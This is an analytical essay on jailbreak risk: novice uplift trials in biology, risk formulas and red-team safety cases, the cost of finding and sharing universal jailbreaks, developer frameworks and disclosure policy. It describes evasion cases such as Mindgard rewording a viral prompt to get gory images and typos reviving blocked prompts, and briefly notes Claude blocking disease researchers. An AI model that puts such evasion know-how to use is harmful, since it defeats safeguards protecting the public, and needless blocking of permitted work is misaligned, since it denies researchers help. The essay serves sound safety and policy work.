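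Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of the participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hindered them. Their abstract makes the slightly stronger claim that these participants "reported little difficulty". Participants who never mentioned a safeguard may have got past it easily or may never have met one, since many biology questions look like ordinary schoolwork or research. Some participants also had experience of prompt engineering or red-teaming. The figure is therefore weak evidence that laypeople can jailbreak models, but it suggests that novices could get a good deal of sensitive help in mid-2025 without much need for a jailbreak.

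Zhang and colleagues also observed that a plausible wrong answer often hindered people more than a refusal, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. If so, an attack with a high jailbreak tax could waste more of a novice's time than a refusal would.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials and received no technical guidance.

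The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed them (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chance of success.

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

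Access to the models may have helped modestly. Among people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059). People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But over the eight weeks they became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the group with models had roughly the access that a perfect jailbreak of the classifiers would have given them, although training could still have made a model refuse occasionally. On this evidence, a layperson who copied an expert's jailbreak in the summer of 2025 would still have been unlikely to complete the core tasks. The setting was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the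 work into separate tasks.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

The laboratory result surprised people who had been following the models' test scores. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One explanation for the gap between the test scores and the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing the work. This would fit the Talos finding that hackers' existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI.

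Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It looks closely at one step that required no manual skill, choosing the right components from a list. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 participants who had access to models as requesting the right components. The notebooks showed that many of them also requested extra components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right components and a suitable method in their last attempt.

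Twelve people went on to complete that task. They were 21 percent of all 56 participants, but 41 percent of the 29 who started the practical work with a sound plan. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, some of the failures that looked like a lack of laboratory skill evidently came from a lack of correct information.

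This matters because models can improve at giving advice much faster than novices can acquire manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written prompts much better than older models did. Both improvements would help novices most. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this claim, because more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But very few completed the whole core sequence.

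A laboratory trial with newer models would help answer this question, but no finished one had been found by November 2026. Reflection, which develops the open-weight model Beam, writes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. It has completed a planning exercise in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But comparing two models with each other can't show how much either helps compared with using no model, and the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The best laboratory estimate therefore still comes from models that were current in the summer of 2025, and anyone who uses it in a risk calculation has to guess how much more the newer ones would help.

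## How should attackers' skill enter a risk estimate?

How much a jailbroken answer helps a novice is only one part of a risk estimate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. It distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is a type of harm such as violent crime, and from an attack, which is a technique such as role-play. Researchers who get an attack to work show that the outcome is possible, but its likelihood also depends on how many people would try the attack and how many of them could make it work.

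### A sum over users, conversations and outputs

Burden and colleagues express the risk of a model *M* as

Risk(*M*) = Σ *P*(*U*) · *P*(*C*|*U*, *M*) · *P*(*o*|*C*, *U*, *M*) · Harm(*o*),

where the sum covers every combination of user *U*, conversation *C* and output *o*. *P*(*U*) is the probability of each type of user, such as someone who wants to build a weapon. *P*(*C*|*U*, *M*) is the probability that this user has a particular conversation with the model, and *P*(*o*|*C*, *U*, *M*) is the probability that the conversation produces a particular output. Harm(*o*) is a score for how harmful the output is.

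An attacker's skill affects the result mainly through *P*(*C*|*U*, *M*), because a skilled attacker is more likely to write a prompt that works. Suppose that one user in 1,000 wants instructions for a weapon, that 5 percent of those users come up with a suitable jailbreak, and that it works half the time. The chance that a random user gets the instructions is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 40,000. If somebody then posts the jailbreak and 60 percent of the users who want the instructions paste it, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,300. That is 12 times as high, although neither the model nor the users' skill has changed.

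Burden and colleagues consider the full sum practically impossible to calculate, for four reasons. Nobody can list all possible users, conversations and outputs, and people who mean no harm may still cause it. Representative data is hard to collect and may be biased. The probabilities depend on one another in complex ways that can change over time. Finally, the sum has far too many terms, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token messages.

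Change over time makes it especially hard to estimate what laypeople can do, because a single forum post can alter *P*(*C*|*U*, *M*) for thousands of people overnight. Burden and colleagues instead use the simplest successful conversation as a guide to risk, but this doesn't capture the change either, because a prompt's complexity score stays the same after somebody posts it.

The formula also leaves out the user's skill in the harmful field. Harm(*o*) depends only on the output, so a laboratory procedure gets the same score whether a virologist or a beginner receives it. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, few novices completed the core tasks, even with models that had no safety classifiers. This suggests that the same answer can be much less dangerous when a novice receives it than when an expert does.

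### Measuring safeguards in hours

Clymer and colleagues replace the sum over conversations with the time an attacker needs, which a developer can measure. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set threshold. The safety case covers only attackers who are novices in the field they would use to cause harm and have less than $30,000 to spend. The paper defines an "attempt" as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route.

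The calculation starts with a red team. Specialists write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as a model without safeguards would give. The results give a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines these curves and extends them to longer periods.

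Constant bans would disrupt this test, so the red-teamers keep their accounts. Whenever the system would have banned one of them, the developer adds time to that person's total. A second red team works out how much to add by looking for ways around the identity checks.

Patching needs a similar adjustment. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak may be able to use only a few answers a day, because practical work takes up the rest of the day, so the developer may patch the flaw before the novice asks for more. A red-teamer could put all the requests through the same jailbreak in one sitting. The developer in the example therefore patches every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

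To estimate how many novices would give up, the developer has to combine red-team hours with estimates of how a novice's chance of success grows with time and how long novices are willing to keep trying. The model has seven inputs (some of the symbols here differ from the paper's).

| Input | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Expected number of attempts per year | Specialists in the threat |
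| *H* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Specialists in the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of the time novices will spend on an attempt | Specialists in the threat |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Specialists in the threat |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with an unguarded assistant | Specialists, using tests of the model's capabilities |
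| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant | Specialists, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil *r* requests | Red team |

In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

*R* = *nH* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral multiplies the chance of success for each possible length of attempt by the share of novices who would spend that long, then adds up the results. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. In a position paper, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for a similar comparison that tests how much a model adds to what people could already do with conventional tools.

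The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which must be a mistake. Taken literally, the formula would mean that even an assistant with very weak safeguards adds no risk.

The red team's results determine the success curve for the guarded assistant, *p*ₚₒₛₜ:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

A novice with the guarded assistant eventually gets as far as one with the unguarded assistant, but needs an extra *E*(*r*) of time to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice with the unguarded assistant makes two requests a day and has a 10 percent chance of success after 60 requests, or 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 50 days, a novice with the guarded assistant needs 80 days to reach the same 10 percent. If 40 percent of novices would keep going for 30 days but only 5 percent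 for 80, the safeguards stop seven out of eight of those who would otherwise have got that far.

### Are red-teamers a safe substitute for novices?

Clymer and colleagues assume that red-teamers are more competent than novices on average, have at least as many resources and are well motivated. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays bonuses to those who do the most to raise the estimated risk, and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

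The red-teamers also have an easier task. They can attempt the requests in any order, while a novice needs the answers in the order the work requires. Like the participants in Anthropic's public challenge, they learn immediately how good an answer is. If people with these advantages need hundreds of hours, a typical novice working alone will probably need at least as long.

However, a large group can find a jailbreak that a smaller, more skilled group misses. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 5 percent chance of finding one in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. If 10,000 hobbyists each have a 0.1 percent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed, although each hobbyist is 50 times less likely to do so than each red-teamer. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the safety case it helped produce, also points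 out that more people will try to evade the safeguards once the model is in use.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their model's assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious values. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts per year, *n*, is fixed. An assistant with a reputation for being easy to jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried, so a cautious developer would have to raise *n*.

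They also assume that attempts are independent, although many novices could be using the same jailbreak. This doesn't affect expected damage, which is the sum of the expected damage from each attempt, whether or not the attempts are linked. The expected total does depend on the success curve reflecting the jailbreaks novices can actually get. Links between attempts make it more likely that several succeed in the same month, which could be much worse than the same number spread over several years.

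### When somebody shares a jailbreak

Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) falls to almost nothing for everyone who has it. Clymer and colleagues plan for this by having the red team keep working after the model's release. Red-teamers search social media and black markets as a novice could, with a similar budget. If one of them can buy a working jailbreak for $500, the estimated cost of evading the safeguards falls accordingly. Bounties, black-market purchases and daily patching are meant to disable a jailbreak before many novices can use it.

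These measures may fail, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak gives all of them unrestricted access. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and then advance as fast as someone with an unguarded assistant.

In the published example, risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because attempts are slow. The developer commits to fixing a dangerous deployment within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model. The safety case therefore depends on a forecast that the risk over the next month would stay below the threshold even if the safeguards failed completely today.

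The three-month figure depends on the example's inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. They also assume that the leaked jailbreak doesn't change how often people start an attempt. That is probably optimistic, because people who gave up earlier may try again once they hear that the safeguards no longer work. The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, and identifying it could take much longer if a small group keeps the jailbreak private.

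The argument works best for slow projects such as making a pathogen. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. A hacker who needs only one malicious program could get it on the first day of a leak, long before the developer's month was over.

### An invented example

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on sharing. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that *N* = 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model. Finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours, and *d* = 2 percent of them would spend that long. Reusing a shared one takes an hour, which *s* = 60 percent would spend. If a shared jailbreak works for a fraction *a* of the year, the number of people who get through is

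*N*[*as* + (1 − *a*)*d*].

| Share of the year with a working shared jailbreak | Approximate days | People who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 183 | 310 |
| 1 | 365 | 600 |

A shared jailbreak that worked for about 13 days a year would double the number of people who succeed from 20 to 40. This assumes that people try at an even rate throughout the year, that everyone can find the shared jailbreak while it works, and that nobody delays an attempt until one is available. It also assumes that everyone who spends the necessary time succeeds, and that anyone willing to spend 40 hours would also spend one.

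The total depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If only a quarter of the people came across the shared jailbreak, the total at *a* = 0.1 would fall from 78 to about 35. If people were willing to wait, it could rise as high as 600, because those who tried in a month when no jailbreak was available could try again when one was. A realistic estimate would need evidence about how long people would wait, as well as how skilled they are.

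The example also suggests that patching shared jailbreaks faster helps more than making jailbreaks harder to find. If the developer makes jailbreaks so much harder to find that *d* halves to 1 percent, while *a* stays at 0.1, the total falls from 78 to 69. If the developer instead patches shared jailbreaks twice as fast, so that *a* halves to 0.05, the total falls to 49. In practice the two are connected, because a jailbreak that is harder to find will probably be available for less of the year. A developer that measures only expert hours could still overlook the larger benefit of patching faster.

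Someone who jailbreaks a model may still fail to cause harm. If 78 people a year jailbroke a model, and it raised each person's chance of causing harm by 1 in 1,000, we would expect 0.078 additional successful attempts a year.

### Two opposite errors

Assuming that everybody can use every expert success is equivalent to setting *a* to 1, which gives 600 people in the example. Assuming that each novice works alone is equivalent to setting *a* to 0, which gives 20 people. If a shared jailbreak works for a tenth of the year, the first estimate is nearly eight times the correct number and the second is about a quarter of it.

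The first error is easy to make after reading that researchers have broken a leading model, particularly if the report doesn't mention whether they released the attack. The second is easy to make when reading red-team results, because the hours experts spent look like a direct measure of the work a novice would have to do. Proportionally, the first error is worse if shared jailbreaks work for less than about 56 days a year, and the second is worse above that.

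Assuming that anyone can repeat an expert's attack can also make *s* too high. An attack that requires a long, improvised conversation might be public all year, but few people could use it. If only 5 percent of would-be misusers could, the total at *a* = 0.5 would be 35 instead of 310. Someone estimating risk therefore needs to know how hard an attack is to reuse as well as whether it has leaked.

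How much sharing matters also depends on how well the model resists attack. Rearranging the formula gives *N*[*d* + *a*(*s* − *d*)]. When a jailbreak is almost as easy to find as it is to copy, *s* − *d* is close to zero and sharing makes little difference.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that some models are close to this point. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of simple techniques met this standard, compared with 385 of 500 combinations that experts put together. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini.

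Those differences in skill are large, but they do little to protect these two models. A random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, far below the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. A layperson would still need the software and the collection of 67 techniques that FAR.AI's researchers had assembled, so starting from nothing would cost more. A leaked jailbreak would matter most for models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's test, because novices would have little chance of finding one without help.

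### Attackers in developers' frameworks

Twelve companies had published policies for managing severe AI risks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under these policies, companies usually assess a model's capabilities first and consider attackers' capabilities when they assess the safeguards.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber threshold doesn't specify what kind of attacker the model would help. Resources are also different from skill, since a practised jailbreaker may have little money and a well-funded group may have to hire one.

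When a model reaches one of these thresholds, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. It may consider how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how likely people are to misuse the model or get around the safeguards, how widely the model will be available, and how often similar misuse has happened before. These factors roughly correspond to terms in Burden and colleagues' formula, but Google weighs them by judgement and says its assessments will often be partly subjective.

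Google may also take other companies' models into account. If an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own is less likely to add much risk. This makes sense for a single release because, as FAR.AI warns, attackers can use another model. But if every developer reasoned this way, they could all justify their releases by pointing to the least protected model on the market.

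Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a failed attack by the company's own testers proves little if a real attacker would put in much more effort. Their plan therefore gives the red team extra advantages in "misuse stress tests", such as knowing exactly how the safeguards work or facing a version with looser settings. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weaknesses.

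If a well-informed red team can't break a weakened system, an ordinary attacker will probably have trouble with the full version. The size of the advantage the red team should have is harder to determine. Full knowledge of the safeguards might make up for a few weeks of work by one outsider, but perhaps not for a year of work by thousands. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues attempted to relate the two in a model published a month later.

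OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The rewrite followed signs that a new model, Astra, was approaching the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A user of such a model needs much less hacking skill, so the safeguards become the main obstacle for an unskilled user and a copied jailbreak becomes more valuable.

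In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong welcomed the 2025 version for correcting a "deeply confused" approach to misuse. They also wanted OpenAI to state which threats and attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, apparently with the theft of its models in mind. A similar statement would be useful for jailbreaks, because without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company that calls its safeguards sufficient means sufficient against a curious teenager or a professional red team.

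Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks comes closer to distinguishing finding a jailbreak from copying one. Its "ease of weaponization" axis roughly corresponds to *s* in the invented example, and its "discoverability" axis affects *a*. The scale rates individual jailbreaks, however, so it doesn't estimate the risk from a whole model.

### The strongest attacker or the typical one?

The main reason to judge a model by its strongest attacker is that only one person has to find a universal jailbreak before others can use it. A single successful misuser could be enough to cause a harm such as a pandemic, so low average skill among attackers is little reassurance. What the strongest attacker can do today may also be a reasonable guide to what ordinary people will be able to do later, if AI systems that search for jailbreaks continue to improve.

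But requiring a model to withstand the best attackers can be too blunt a standard to guide decisions. The AI Security Institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tried, so all of those systems would currently fail, whether they resisted for ten minutes or for weeks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Stricter safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work, as when Claude blocked disease researchers during a hantavirus outbreak.

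Judging by a typical attacker makes it easier to set a standard that companies can meet. FAR.AI's minimum standard requires models to resist readily accessible attacks, because other developers already use defences that stop them. The researchers do not claim that a model that passes is safe. They argue that deciding how much protection is enough would require detailed modelling of attackers, but that failing against common attacks shows a model lacks protection that better engineering could have provided.

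A typical attacker also makes a limited number of attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) gives an automated attacker a maximum number of strategies and a maximum number of turns for each, then measures the probability of a jailbreak within those limits. A developer could set the limits at what an ordinary user might plausibly try and compare the result with that under much higher limits. This would be more informative than a single success rate, though the developer would still have to find out how persistent real attackers are.

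For common crimes such as fraud, a risk estimate should usually assume a typical attacker rather than an expert, because the total harm depends on how many people get help. A crude jailbreak that works for everybody could add many more phishing emails than a brilliant one that only three people can use.

The weakness of this standard is that an attack can go from specialised to typical in a day. FAR.AI excludes attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the target, partly because they are often more complex and expensive. This excludes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, even though a layperson could use the finished string. A test based on what laypeople can do by themselves would miss this attack until somebody shared it.

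A risk estimate needs both skilled and unskilled attackers, because they inform different inputs. Skilled red-teamers can show how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, but the best way to learn how many people can reuse it is to give the finished version to people without their skill. The developer's records of leaks and patches can help show how long such a jailbreak would stay available, although they won't include jailbreaks the developer never discovered.

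The balance between the two also depends on whether the developer can withdraw access. With a hosted model, fast patching can keep *a* low enough that the abilities of people working alone matter. With an open-weight model, *a* stays close to 1 once somebody shares a universal jailbreak or a version without safeguards, and the number of people who can misuse the model depends on how easily they can copy the expert's work.

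## Should researchers publish the jailbreaks they find?

Publishing a jailbreak lets more people copy it, but it can also push the developer to fix it sooner. Creo and colleagues worry mainly about copying. They describe new academic attacks as an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that can cause harm by spreading, and call for responsible disclosure without explaining what that would involve.

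### The argument for caution

Creo and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary users write attacks that are about as simple as normal conversation.
2. Developers' defences are improving and can keep up with simple attacks.
3. Academic research may be the only source of truly new, highly complex attacks.
4. If researchers publish such an attack, laypeople could copy it and do widespread harm before the defences adapt.

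Although the toxicity filter has weaknesses, the logs do suggest that most users wrote simple attacks. The evidence that defences keep up is weaker, because it comes from a single fall in toxic replies in WildChat. Newer classifiers make that claim plausible for the best-guarded models, but it is less plausible for models that are still easy to break, such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for the coding assistants in Talos's logs.

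People outside academia also look for new attacks. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards by using several AI agents together. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Journalists, criminals and automated attackers search for jailbreaks too. An NBC News report in the AI Incident Database describes a jailbreak that worked consistently on four OpenAI models, though GPT-5, the company's flagship at the time, refused in all 20 tests.

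The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to universal jailbreaks that have broken the best-guarded models. Most of these came from skilled testers, many of whom work for companies or governments, not universities. What those testers release could substantially help people who couldn't find such an attack themselves.

How much difference publishing a jailbreak makes depends more on the attack's form than on its complexity, since a finished template is far easier to copy than a long, improvised conversation. It also depends on how quickly the developer patches the attack.

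### The case for publication

Security researchers have long argued that publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic endorses this view of software flaws in its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards. The argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because only the developer can install the fix and a private report could give it all the information it needs. But private reporting works only if the developer has a channel for reports and acts on them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent provided no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

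A private report may also reach too few companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect their models. A researcher who wants to warn every company has to fill in a separate form for each, with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Publishing the jailbreak reaches all the companies at once, but it also reaches everyone else.

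Publication also lets outsiders check what researchers and companies claim. Nguyen and colleagues could rerun earlier attacks and show how much the success rates depended on the judge only because the original researchers had published their methods. Only someone who has the technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 can directly test Anthropic's claim that it blocks that technique almost every time. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but the public heard this verdict from Anthropic.

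Buyers and regulators also need to know about jailbreaks. A hospital can't plan for a weakness in its chatbot if nobody has told it. Governments can misjudge a jailbreak they know too little about, as may have happened in the Fable 5 dispute. The export controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Anthropic later complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, better information at the start might have prevented the suspension, which lasted more than two weeks.

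### When a method outlives the patch

Developers can fix a published jailbreak without stopping the method behind it. Shen and colleagues found that typing errors alone could revive some blocked prompts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by letting the company raise a jailbreak's rating if the attack exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

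A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that people who find a jailbreak independently use it *u* times a day, and that it would stay open for *L* days if nobody published it. Publication raises its use to *n* times a day but leads to a patch after *T* days. Reworded versions then get *v* uses a day for another *M* days. Publication reduces total misuse only if

*nT* + *vM* < *uL*.

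In a made-up example, an unpublished jailbreak is used once a day for 200 days, for a total of 200 uses. If publication raises that to 50 uses a day but leads to a complete fix in three days, the total is 150, so publication helps slightly. But if reworded versions still work and are used twice a day for the remaining 197 days, the total rises to 544.

Telling the developer first can remove *nT*, because the patch is ready before anyone reads about the attack. It doesn't remove *vM*, so a researcher whose method survives rewording has to decide whether the benefits of letting others study it outweigh the continuing misuse. Telling the developer first achieves even less with open-weight models, and two of the four models that NBC News jailbroke were open-weight.

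### Between silence and full release

Researchers can choose how much of a jailbreak to publish, because readers need different details. A developer needs the exact prompt to reproduce the problem, and another researcher may need the code. A buyer or regulator mostly needs to know which model failed, on what kind of request and after how much effort. A layperson gets the most help from the finished prompt, which buyers have little use for.

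**Publishing results without prompts** therefore keeps many of the benefits while giving people who want to copy the attacks little to work with. The AI Security Institute did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which states how many hours its experts needed to break systems. Li and colleagues went further and released their successful conversations with sensitive material removed. When prompts are withheld, readers have to trust the researchers' account. Even without prompts, knowing that an attack exists can help a skilled attacker decide where to look.

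**Private notice with a deadline** is common in software security. The researcher tells the developer about the flaw and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not a fix is ready. The deadline discourages the developer from ignoring the report, but if the developer misses it, the researcher must either publish a working attack or back down. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator can help. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, has also handled a jailbreak, which it described in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*.

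**Delaying the code's release** lets researchers describe an attack while developers work on a defence. The delay matters most for programs that search for jailbreaks, because they can stay useful after a patch. JailExpert and Franco's toolkit are already public, so they are easier to check but also easier for laypeople to run.

**Sharing the attack with vetted researchers** allows independent checks without making it public. Government institutes already do some of this work. The UK government says its AI Security Institute will continue helping developers strengthen their models before release. If a company chooses the researchers, however, it could exclude its critics.

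These options are easier to use if developers know how to handle reports. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how to adapt the disclosure of software bugs to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies suggested principles for programmes that pay for reports and for those that only receive them. They drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming competition. They also thought the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

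To spare people from filling in multiple forms, Longpre and colleagues built one that can send the same report to many organisations. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has only six required fields, and the reporter chooses who receives the result. Like Longpre's 2025 work on third-party flaw disclosure, it covers any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. The researchers acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and their system doesn't store reports. They haven't yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

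A universal jailbreak shows why such coordination could help. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, noted in May that the AI Security Institute had reported one that produced prohibited cyber content on every query tested. The newsletter called findings of this kind "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

### What the bounties allow

Companies that pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks usually require the finders to keep them secret. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak for biological threats. Participants may say that they took part, but they sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish anything they submit. It has a separate programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

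OpenAI (2026) left jailbreaks out of the public safety bounty it launched in March, saying that it runs private campaigns for certain harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its private campaign on biological risks a continuing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

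Google's AI bug bounty program, announced in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report them.

Secrecy makes sense for a universal jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon. But a nondisclosure agreement that continues after the fix also prevents the finder from warning people that the fix doesn't work. A researcher who instead notifies the developer and sets a deadline for publication can still give that warning. A reasonable compromise would be to let researchers bound by these agreements publish their results, without the prompts, after a set period.

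The agreements bind only people who join. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and some people post jailbreaks on social media.

### Mindgard and the viral prompt

Private reporting can go wrong. In early May 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems, examined a prompt that ChatGPT users were sharing because it produced strange, funny images. They changed a word or two and got ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised images. They reported this to OpenAI that month and received only an automated reply, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished in June. The researchers believe OpenAI tried to block the prompt, but say they easily got around the block.

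OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, saying it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." Mindgard's researchers told the BBC that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. The BBC saw some of the images but didn't publish the prompt.

In July, Mindgard revealed that the prompt also worked on other companies' image generators, including Grok. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the company reported the Grok problem on 12 June, got an automated reply the same day and published 32 days later. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard supplied a video of the prompt working, but that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

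The order of events suggests that OpenAI responded faster to press attention than to a private report, though it may already have been working on a better fix. The claim that the fix failed comes from Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing and benefits from publicity about weak safeguards. The Axios test also shows why outsiders need more than a company's demonstration, since a journalist who has the prompt can try it but most readers can't.

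The case is awkward for Creo and colleagues' argument because the attack started as a joke that ordinary users were sharing, and it took very little effort to change. Withholding the final prompt probably gave less protection than usual, because the original was already public and anyone who read the coverage knew that small changes could make it much more harmful.

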